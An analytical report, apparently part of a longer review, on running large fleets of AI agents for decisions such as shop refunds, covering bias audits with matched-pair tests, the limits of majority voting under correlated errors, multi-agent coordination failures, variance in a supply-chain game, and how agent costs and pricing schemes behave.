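In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests concerned job applications, credit files and emergency patients, and used names chosen to signal race and gender. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant effect of names on ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates was about 0.2 percentage points.

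Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, collected 7,909 decisions from four models and also found no consistent effect in lending. They found a small effect in some hiring tests, where white men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that signs of group membership changed 2.2% of decisions across 11 models, which is within the study's allowance for noise. Signs of authority changed 5.8%, and the framing of the question changed 5.0%. In customer service, all three effects were close to zero.

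These results are encouraging, but names are a weak signal. The studies by Vohra and Ravikiran and by Morla and colleagues also used only 12 to 24 basic profiles in each field. Priest cites earlier research in which models judged speakers of African American English harshly but did not show this prejudice when the text stated the speaker's race.

A model can also make the same decisions regardless of applicants' names and still tell the names apart. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports no difference in decisions across 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with Black-associated and White-associated names. But the models represented the difference between the names internally, and amplifying that signal could reverse decisions. Retraining a tiny part of one model made it consistently biased. A bank that adapts a model to its own work should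 therefore repeat the name test afterwards.

Changing the neighbourhood produced much larger gaps, at least in small models. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) showed four open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications. The versions differed only in the area's share of minority residents and its relative income, and the two income figures were kept within ten points of each other. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the New York applications from mostly Hispanic areas, but 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from mostly White areas.

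Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it denied both versions, it tended to list more reasons for the minority-area one, which would give that applicant more to fix before reapplying. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably help. A bank would probably choose much larger models today, and it could leave the share of minority residents out of the prompt. It would still need to check other details, such as postcodes, that carry some of the same information.

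### How much people differ

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a "noise audit" at an insurance company. Underwriters, the staff who set premiums, priced the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two prices, equivalent to one underwriter asking for $9,500 and the other for $16,700. Claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, differed by 43%.

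These figures measure the gap between two prices, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of refund decisions that differ. But they show that an insurance customer's premium already depended heavily on who happened to handle the file, and that managers had badly underestimated the problem.

Agents that run on one model with one set of instructions don't vary in strictness the way human clerks do. But different instructions can make them vary. In DRIP-R, agents with a "very helpful" persona refused fewer returns than agents with a "direct" one. This supports Trefler's worry about letting each team write its own prompts. A company can find out whether agents would treat customers more equally than its staff do by running a noise audit on both, using the same cases.

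### A matched-pair test for the refund fleet

In a matched-pair test, testers send an agent two requests that differ in one feature and compare the results. The shop could use this to check whether its refund agents favour customers who write fluent English over those who make mistakes typical of second-language writers. Testers write both versions of each past request, check that the facts match, and send the versions in separate runs to a test copy of the shop's systems.

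Testing each application in a separate run matters because models recognise an obvious comparison. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank applications that were identical except for the name, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked about the purpose of such requests, the models usually described them as fairness or bias tests.

Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which only the fluent version gets a refund, and c the number in which only the other version does. The gap in refund rates is (b − c) / n. To see whether chance could explain it, the shop can use McNemar's test, as Agarwal and colleagues did. The test calculates

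(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the agents had no bias, this value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

The number of pairs required depends on the gap g that the shop wants to detect and on d, the share of pairs that end differently. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, it is roughly

n = 7.85 × d / g²

If 6% of pairs end differently, which is close to GPT-5-mini's rate in Priest's experiment, detecting a gap of two percentage points requires about 1,180 pairs (7.85 × 0.06 / 0.02²).

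| Share of pairs that end differently | Pairs needed for a gap of 2 points | Pairs needed for a gap of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 590 | 9,400 |
| 6% | 1,180 | 18,800 |
| 30% | 5,900 | 94,200 |

Detecting a difference between refund rates of 80% and 78% among unmatched customers would take about 6,500 people in each group, and the groups might differ in other ways. Each matched pair should start from a different past request, because a hundred rewrites of 12 requests would show little about how the agents handle other requests.

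Suppose the shop sends 1,200 pairs. In 48 of them only the fluent version gets a refund, and in 24 only the other version does. The gap is two percentage points and the test value is 8, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If half of the fleet's 500,000 daily customers wrote like the disadvantaged group, they would get 5,000 fewer refunds a day.

If the split were 37 to 35 instead, the shop would have no evidence of bias, but 72 of its 1,200 pairs (6%) would still have ended differently for a reason that shouldn't matter. To find out why, the shop should also send pairs of identical messages. If 5% of those end differently, most of the 6% is due to chance, and standardising customers' language won't remove it.

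Comparing more than two groups requires extra care because the spread between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of groups, even without bias. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues divided the spread across six groups by the difference between two repeated runs. They got about 2.4 and took it for substantial bias. But the spread of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six numbers with two.

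### When customers should get different answers

An agent can treat customers equally and still take relevant facts into account. Suppose two customers miss a shop's return deadline by a week, one of them because she was in hospital. If the policy allows discretion for hardship, the shop can fairly refund her and refuse the other. Bereavement fares, the subject of a ruling against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice, also make allowance for a customer's circumstances.

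The company should decide in advance which facts may change a decision, within the limits of anti-discrimination law. It can then test for both kinds of mistake by checking that adding the hospital stay changes the result and that changing the name does not. An agent that refused everyone would pass the name test but fail the hospital test. Priest ran a similar check by adding a documented bank error to some complaints and presenting others as the customer's own mistake. The difference between these two edits was at least 49 times any system's biggest gap between styles.

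Discretion can still favour customers who are good at asking for it. In DRIP-R, anxious and outgoing customers got results slightly closer to what they wanted, and agreeable customers got results slightly further from it, although the correlations were weak (0.11 at most). An undemanding customer might never mention the hospital stay. The shop can reduce this advantage by asking everyone who misses the deadline why and requiring the same evidence from each.

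Someone must still judge whether a broken phone, for example, counts as hardship. Passing such cases to staff won't guarantee equal treatment either, given how much the underwriters differed. The shop could have one person settle each new question, write the answer into the policy and apply it to every later customer with the same problem.

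## Do many agents together make fewer or more errors?

If a shop gives a difficult refund to several agents instead of one, they may catch each other's mistakes, as when two agents outvote a third that misread the policy. They may also spread mistakes, as when a triage agent passes on the wrong delivery date and every later agent relies on it. Experiments have found both effects. Extra agents tend to help when their errors have different causes and the work divides into separate parts, and tend to do harm when each agent has to build on another's output.

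### What a vote can correct

Suppose three agents decide the same refund separately, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the shop follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. Now suppose that half of each agent's errors have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in the returns policy. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, model this by assuming that with probability ρ all the agents are right or wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently. With ρ = 0.5, the majority is wrong with probability

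0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.064

or 6.4%. Adding more voters barely improves on this, because the error rate can't fall below ρ times the rate for one agent. The table applies the two formulas to a fleet making 500,000 decisions a day.

| Agents voting on each case | Error rate, independent errors | Wrong decisions a day | Error rate, half of errors shared | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
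| 1 | 10% | 50,000 | 10% | 50,000 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 14,000 | 6.4% | 32,000 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4,300 | 5.4% | 27,000 |
| 13 | 0.01% | 50 | 5.0% | 25,000 |

A company can find out which half of the table applies to it by having two agents decide the same past cases and counting how many both get wrong. Two agents that each have a 10% error rate should both be wrong on about 10 of 1,000 cases if their errors are independent, and on about 55 if half are shared.

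Liu and colleagues also study hierarchies, in which small groups vote and pass their results up to further votes. They prove that each layer makes the answer more reliable if messages are clear enough and errors independent enough. Below that sharp threshold, each layer makes the answer less reliable, until the final answer is no better than a coin toss. They tested this only in simulations that share the theory's assumptions.

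### A promise of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for voting. Its authors work for Lyzr, which sells AI agents. The system splits a job into small steps, such as listing the items on an invoice, and gives each step to five agents that run on different companies' models. Software groups answers with the same meaning, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as one answer, and picks the largest group. If too few agents agree, the system adds more, up to 13. According to the paper, this cuts an error rate of 5% per step to 0.11% with five agents and to 3.4 per million with 13, which is the defect rate allowed by the Six Sigma manufacturing standard.

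These figures appear to be calculations, because the appendix derives them from the formula for independent errors and the paper gives no number of trials. For 13 agents, the formula gives about one error per million, while 3.4 is the Six Sigma limit. Starting with five agents and adding more only after a close vote would exceed that limit. On a yes-or-no question, at least four of the first five agents would be wrong together about 30 times in a million, and under the paper's 60% agreement rule the system would accept their answer without adding more agents.

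Shared errors matter far more. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between the errors of different model families at about 0.08. At that level, their formula for correlated errors allows up to 4,000 errors per million steps (0.08 × 5%). If each of the fleet's 500,000 daily decisions took one such step, that would mean up to 2,000 errors a day instead of two. Patel and colleagues also state that a similar system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but the same formula then gives an error rate of almost 5%, about the same as a single agent's.

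### A million moves without a mistake

Voting has worked in an experiment on a very orderly task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that made all of these moves correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model.

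Each agent in MAKER makes a single move. It receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the position that results. The system keeps asking new agents about the same move until one answer leads every other by three votes. If each agent is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

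p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. Without voting, an agent with the same error rate would make about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. The required lead also grows slowly with the length of the task, so by this formula a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four.

Voting works only if the errors are mostly independent, and here they were. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves, it got no move wrong both times. But a few moves were much harder for the model, for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens, because a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to ramble. Discarding these answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

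Few business decisions are like this puzzle, where every move had one right answer that software could match exactly and the agents already had the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a program could solve the puzzle, but leave open whether important problems divide into such small steps. A company could usually give work this regular to a fixed workflow. Voting is more useful for the steps that workflows leave to a model, such as reading an amount from a scanned invoice.

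### Models often make the same mistakes

On harder questions, even models from different companies tend to fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because it counted weak models as much as strong ones. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so the majority often rejected a correct answer that another model had given.

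*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. A company that upgrades to more accurate models may therefore get fewer errors, but a vote among its agents will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

The same problem affects agents that review other agents' work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, the system in Priest's complaints experiment that assigns a probability to each option. Both graded work against written criteria, and the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human graders sometimes disagreed with each other. Even so, a second AI opinion seems to help much less than the formula for independent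 errors implies. Code that compares a refund with the price on the order fails for different reasons from a language model, so it can catch mistakes that a second agent would repeat.

### When a team beats one agent

Agents can also divide a job among themselves instead of all doing the same one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this, giving teams and single agents the same tools and total computing budget. It tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, 180 of them on web research, financial analysis, planning and office work, and the rest on programming and command-line tasks. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best.

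The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time, while a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings.

In planning tasks set in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, one agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed doing. Their messages used up computing that a single agent would have spent on the task. Paying for more computing might reduce the loss, but a company would still be paying for discussion that the task doesn't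 require.

On office tasks, the effect of adding agents ranged from an 11% loss to a 6% gain, and the average effect across all the tests was close to zero. Extra agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and this finding held up best under stricter statistical checks. A refund agent that gets 98% of cases right is far above that level, so having several such agents discuss a case is unlikely to be worthwhile.

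Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" factor for each structure, which is easy to misread.

| Structure | How the agents work | Average success | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work apart, and the system joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 7.8 |
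| Hybrid | A coordinator directs agents that also message each other | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 4.4 |

The factor of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent agents got 17 times as many tasks wrong. The ratio of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3, according to the paper, and the success rates in the table suggest that most structures failed about as often as a single agent. The amplification factor also didn't help predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

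Independent agents did worst because the system never compared their answers, so it lacked the voting that made MAKER work. Factual errors fell by 22.7% on average when agents checked each other or a coordinator checked them.

### What gets lost between agents

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), an early catalogue of multi-agent failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that MAST draws on more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks and sorts failures into 14 types in three groups. The first group is design faults, such as unclear roles. In a refund fleet, for example, the triage agent's instructions might leave the delivery check to the refund agent, while the refund agent's instructions are written as if triage had already done it.

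The second group covers misalignment between agents, for example when they work from different versions of the facts. One agent refunds a broken kettle, and another ships a replacement because its copy of the order predates the refund. The third covers poor verification, as when a reviewing agent confirms that a refund form is complete but never compares the amount with the order. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) notes that researchers described such coordination problems decades before language models existed.

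Later experiments measured how much these problems reduce success rates. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a piece of the data and asked the team for an answer that depended on all of it. They compared teams of two to 100 agents with a single agent that had all the data. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate of two-agent teams was 15% to 49% lower than the single agent's, depending on the difficulty of the task. For teams of 50, it was 80% to 100% lower on the two harder levels.

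At the easiest level, agents only had to pool their data, for example to find the largest number any of them held. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models tested, still succeeded at this level more than 40% of the time with 100 agents. The hardest level included sorting all the data and working out which items were connected. In a shop with 50 agents, an easy task would be finding the largest refund any of them had paid, while a hard one would be finding a fraud ring whose members had each dealt with a different agent.

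The agents usually exchanged enough information but failed to combine it. On the easiest level, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88% for partial correctness and only 62% for full success. The test required every agent to give the complete answer, which is stricter than most businesses would need. A shop could avoid the problem by keeping its refunds in one database and searching it with ordinary code.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, looked for the same loss in teams of two. They chose 32 tasks that a model can usually solve alone, such as finding a path on a map, and split the information for each task between two copies of the model. The "tax" is the resulting fall in score. Of the 11 models tested, the weakest lost about half of their solo success. More capable models lost less, but even the strongest lost some. Every model lost the most on spatial tasks, where the two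 copies might describe the same map from different starting points.

Conversations tended to fail in four ways: an agent stated something that neither agent had been told, an agent didn't ask its partner for a missing fact, the pair answered before combining what they knew, or the second agent accepted the first one's answer without working it out again. In a handoff between refund agents, for example, the first could invent a delivery date and the second never look it up. Adding instructions against all four errors recovered a substantial part of the loss, so a company can reduce the loss without waiting for a better model.

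Both experiments split the information on purpose. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that many other comparisons are misleading because the team often gets more tools or more text than the single agent. They gave five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 the same information about 100 prediction-market questions. No difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With only 100 questions, they could easily have missed a real difference, but the result suggests that what information each agent has may matter more than how a company arranges its agents.

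### Thirty identical runs of the Beer Game

In all these experiments the team finishes one task and stops. In a supply chain, each decision changes the situation the next agent faces. Business schools have taught this since the 1960s with the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory supply beer to customers. Each week every player decides how much to order from the next player up the chain. Unsold beer costs money to store, and late deliveries incur a penalty. Shipments typically take two weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other.

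Human players tend to overreact. A small rise in sales leads the retailer to order a little extra, the wholesaler takes this for a trend and orders more still, and the factory ends up with huge swings in orders. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to AI agents. They ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same customer demand, instructions and rules. The agents' costs varied widely between runs, whereas a stable ordering policy would have produced nearly the same orders every time.

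| Model | Average total cost | Cost of the worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in a given week barely differed between runs. The wholesaler's orders differed more, and the distributor's and the factory's differed most. The differences also grew from week to week within each role.

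Suppose customers buy 10 crates of beer every week. In one run the retailer orders 10, and in another it orders 12 to be safe. In the second run the wholesaler's stock falls by two more crates, so it orders 15. The distributor runs short, mistakes this for a surge in demand and orders 22. Two weeks later the extra beer arrives, everyone has too much, and orders collapse. The two runs now have different stocks and deliveries on the way, so later decisions differ even more.

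Long and colleagues call this growth in differences between identical runs the agent bullwhip. To measure it, they take the variance across runs of one player's orders in a given week and divide it by the variance for the player one step closer to the customer. A ratio above 1 means the differences grew at that link. If the ratio were 2 at each of the three links, the factory's orders would have eight times the variance of the retailer's.

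Voting did not help. The researchers had each agent make every decision 10 times, and then 100 times, and use the most common order, but the runs still differed greatly. They attribute this to the agents' lack of a sound ordering policy. The agents overreact to late deliveries and forget about beer already on its way, so extra samples repeat the same poor reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because a policy wrong in the same way each time would produce identical runs. Perhaps the vote comes out at 12 crates in one run and 13 in another, and the overreaction then enlarges the difference.

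Without any special adjustments, GPT-5 mini's average costs were 33% lower than those of student teams playing under the same conditions, and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. But a company runs its supply chain only once, so it can't rely on the average, and these figures imply that GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than an average student team's game.

Better information and spending limits both reduced costs. Showing every agent the current customer demand cut costs by about 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. Adding five weeks of history and analysis helped a weaker model but made the more advanced ones do worse than they did with current demand alone. A fixed budget, which stopped agents from placing panicky orders, cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The most effective remedy was further training that rewarded the agents for lowering the cost of the whole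 chain, though a company can do this only if it has access to the model and to data on total costs.

### Which work suits a fleet

Refunds are among the easiest work to spread across a fleet, because one customer's case rarely depends on another's. If 10,000 agents each decide their own cases, they don't have to wait for one another or risk misreading each other's messages. The error rate per case stays the same as for one agent, although a shared fault can still affect them all at once. Errors become more likely when a company splits a single refund among a triage agent, a policy agent and a payment agent. Unless the steps need different permissions, one agent with the whole file will probably make fewer mistakes.

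Research that divides into separate questions suits a team with a coordinator. DBS Bank prepares credit memos with chains of 70 to 80 agents, and some of that work probably divides this way, such as reading a borrower's accounts, checking its industry and searching the news. Deciding how much to lend depends on all of those findings, so it resembles the planning tasks on which teams did worse. It would make sense for several agents to gather the material in parallel and then give all of it to one agent or one loan officer.

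Agents whose decisions feed back into each other need the most caution. A shop might have refund agents that return goods to stock, pricing agents that discount whatever is overstocked, and purchasing agents that reorder whatever sells. Each could pass its own tests, yet together they could make stock swing between shortage and surplus. To catch this, the shop would have to simulate several months of trading with all three, repeat the simulation many times with the same customers, and look at the worst runs as well as the average.

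## Can the cost of a fleet be predicted?

The cost of a single agent run is hard to predict, but the total for a large fleet is much easier to predict because cheap and expensive runs largely cancel out. Large overspends usually come from something that affects many runs at once, such as a price change or a surge in use.

### What one run costs

Model providers charge for input tokens, which the model reads, and charge more for output tokens, which it writes. TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing* lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. An agent usually reads far more than it writes, because its software resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn.

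Don Schuerman, chief technology officer at Pegasystems, argues against agents partly because each step in a process carries forward the text of the earlier ones. In Computer Weekly's *Pegasystems' Don Schuerman*, he describes a process whose first step takes 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the third 1,500. If that pattern continues, ten steps take 27,500 tokens and twenty take 105,000, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the total.

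Providers reduce this cost by caching. They store text the model has already processed and charge much less when the agent sends it again. Suppose a refund agent starts with 4,000 tokens of instructions, policy and tool descriptions, and takes eight turns. Each turn adds 500 tokens to the conversation, 200 of them written by the model. The table uses Claude Fable 5's prices and assumes cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price.

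| Type of text | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 7,500 | 7.5 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Input the model has read before | 38,500 | 38.5 cents | 3.9 cents |
| Output | 1,600 | 8.0 cents | 8.0 cents |
| Total | 47,600 | 54.0 cents | 19.4 cents |

With caching, a fleet making 500,000 such decisions a day would spend about $97,000 a day on tokens. A 16-turn run would cost 39 cents, twice as much as an eight-turn run. The steeper growth that Schuerman describes therefore matters mainly in long runs, where the repeated text eventually accounts for most of the cost.

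The tools an agent uses can cost more than the model's answer. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, charges in credits. In an example from SAMexpert, an answer costs two credits, searching the company's data costs ten, and two actions cost five each, for a total of 22. Failed runs cost money too. If one run in ten fails and the software retries until one succeeds, the average bill per case rises by about 11%.

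The largest cost may be human handling of escalated cases. Sacra's *AI support moves to per-resolution pricing*, an investor research report, puts this at roughly $10 to $15 per case. If the fleet escalates 20% of its cases at $12 each, human handling costs the company $1.2 million a day, over 12 times its token bill.

### How much repeated runs differ

The two most detailed studies of agents' token use are both about programming. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 real software problems and ran each model four times on every problem. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem.

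More expensive runs were not reliably more accurate. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Models also tended to use more tokens on problems that none of them could solve, perhaps because they could not detect when to stop.

Experts' estimates of difficulty were a poor guide to cost. Of the problems that experts thought would take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The agents also predicted their own token use poorly. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and predict its token use before starting work. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. For two older Claude models, forecasting a task cost more than twice as much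 as doing it.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) studied fewer tasks but repeated them more often. The experiment used one model, Kimi K3, on five programming tasks. It combined 12 descriptions of each task with three levels of reasoning effort and ran every combination 15 times, for a total of 2,700 runs.

The median spread in cost between identical runs was a factor of 1.34, so if a typical run costs $1, about two thirds of runs would cost between 75 cents and $1.34. The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, and no way of describing the task made it noticeably narrower. A spread of 1.34 fits the earlier study, because the most expensive of four runs should then cost a little under twice as much as the cheapest.

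Cutting a full specification down to a short statement of what the user wanted raised the average cost by about 30%, and by 115% on one task. Reasoning effort had a larger effect, with the typical run costing 12 cents at the lowest setting and 56 cents at the highest.

A cheap trial run gave a much better forecast than the agents' own guesses. When Smékal predicted the cost of a fifth task using only the results from the other four, the typical error was 161%. One run of the fifth task, which cost 11 cents, cut the typical error to 36%. A shop could do the same by running its agent on a sample of past refunds before setting a budget. It would need its own trial because conversations with customers may vary more or less than programming tasks.

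### Why the total is steadier than its parts

A factor of 1.34 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30% of the average cost of a run. For N independent runs, the relative spread of the total is 30% divided by √N. That is 0.3% over 10,000 runs and 0.04% over the fleet's 500,000 daily runs, or about $40 on a bill of $97,000. Differences in difficulty between refunds add to the spread, but with ten times as much variation per case, the daily total would still vary by only about 0.4%.

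This works only if the costs are independent. If every pair of runs has a correlation ρ, and s is the relative spread of one run, the relative spread of the total is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

A correlation of just 0.01 keeps the spread from ever falling below 3%, however many runs the company adds.

| Runs | Spread of the total, independent costs | Spread of the total, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
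| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 500,000 | 0.04% | 3.0% |

Schuerman tells Computer Weekly that a prompt might get an instant answer, while an almost identical one on another day might take five minutes and use 10% of a monthly token budget. That would alarm someone with a small personal allowance, but such chance variation hardly matters for a large fleet. The bigger concern for the company is anything that makes all its runs more expensive at once.

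### What caused the overruns of 2026

Several organisations overspent on AI in 2026, mostly because people used it more than planned. Uber encouraged its engineers to use coding agents and ranked the engineers by how much they used them. It then spent its AI budget for the year within a few months (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become.

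The US Army brought back token limits in July after troops used up their allowances faster than expected, according to *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (Hale, 2026). *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) mentions a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month. Computer Weekly attributes that bill to a failure to cap employees' use.

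A refund fleet has less of this problem because its workload depends on how many customers want refunds, which shops already forecast. Its costs can still jump for other reasons.

| What changes | Effect on a token bill of $97,000 a day |
|---|---|
| The provider doubles its prices | $97,000 more a day |
| A new model uses 50% more tokens at the same price | $48,000 more a day |
| A holiday rush brings 30% more cases | $29,000 more a day |
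| One case in ten becomes harder and takes 16 turns instead of eight | $9,700 more a day |
| A faulty update makes 100 agents waste $1,000 each over a weekend | $100,000 more that weekend |

The amounts are illustrative, but such changes do happen. Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as an earlier model, according to TechRadar. A new model can also need more tokens for the same work. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on identical problems. *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a software company's chief executive whose agent wasted $1,000 in a weekend. The loss was merely annoying with one agent, but a fleet can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

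Because chance moves the average cost per case so little, a company can use it as an alarm. If the average rises by 5% overnight, something has almost certainly changed, and staff can look for a new model version, an unusual group of cases or agents stuck repeating a step.

### Who bears the risk

A company that pays by the token bears all of these risks. It pays for long runs, failed runs and price rises, but it also saves money when it makes its agents more efficient. Other pricing schemes move some of the risk to the supplier.

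| How the company pays | Who pays when runs need more tokens | Who pays when more cases arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | The company | The company |
| Per resolution | The supplier | The company |
| Pegasystems' flat price per case | Pegasystems | The company |
| Prepaid credits with a hard cap | The company, until the cap stops the agent | The company, until the cap stops the agent |

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges $0.99 each time its agent Fin resolves a conversation. At that price, the fleet would cost $396,000 a day if it resolved 400,000 cases daily, about four times the token bill in the example. But the price also covers the software, and Intercom negotiates separate prices for high volumes.

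The cost therefore depends heavily on what counts as a resolution. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. But Intercom's own help page, *Fin AI Agent outcomes* by Sher, says a resolution also counts when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, even if the customer was frustrated. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and it doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person.

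This protects the company from paying for repeated attempts, but it gives the supplier a reason to count a customer's silence as success. The supplier could earn the same 99 cents whether the agent wrongly refuses a refund or correctly pays it. The company also still pays its own staff to handle the cases Fin passes on.

Pegasystems (Pega) goes further and promises not to charge for tokens. It announced in June that customers of its new software would pay a flat price for each completed case, such as a change to an existing order, however much of Pega's AI the case used. Techzine notes that this could in theory cost Pega a fortune. Schuerman replies that most of the work runs on conventional software whose costs are easy to estimate.

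The promise is credible because, in Trefler's design, the model does most of its reasoning before a workflow goes live. Schuerman argues that rules can handle at least 60% to 70% of high-volume critical processes. If fixed workflows handled 65% of the fleet's cases at almost no token cost, the daily token bill would fall from $97,000 to about $34,000. In an experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, workflows cost about a hundredth as much as an agent, which also suggests that the savings can be large.

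Pega says that many customers could save more than 20 times, but that figure comes from its own calculator, and the announcement gives no price per case. The promise also covers only Pega's AI, so a bank whose Claude or Gemini agent calls a Pega workflow would presumably still pay that model's provider for the agent's tokens.

### What happens when the money runs out

A hard cap limits the bill, but the work still has to be done. After its overrun, Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An engineer who reaches the limit can switch to another tool or write code by hand. If a cap stops an agent that processes refunds, the customers waiting for them have no similar workaround.

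Topedia's *Copilot Studio billing and capacity enforcement was activated* (2025) reports that Microsoft disables custom Copilot Studio agents when a company reaches 125% of its prepaid capacity, though conversations already under way can continue. Anyone who tries to use a disabled agent may see a message that it has reached its usage limit and that they should "try again later", according to Microsoft's support page. Credits reset at the start of each month, so the wait could last weeks. An administrator can avoid it by buying more capacity or switching to pay-as-you-go billing, but the company then loses the certainty about cost that the cap provided.

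Intercom's *How to manage your Fin AI Agent usage* says that when a company reaches its hard limit, Fin stops answering in both new and existing conversations until the next billing period, so the cap can interrupt a case. Any steps the company has set up for handing customers over to a person still run.

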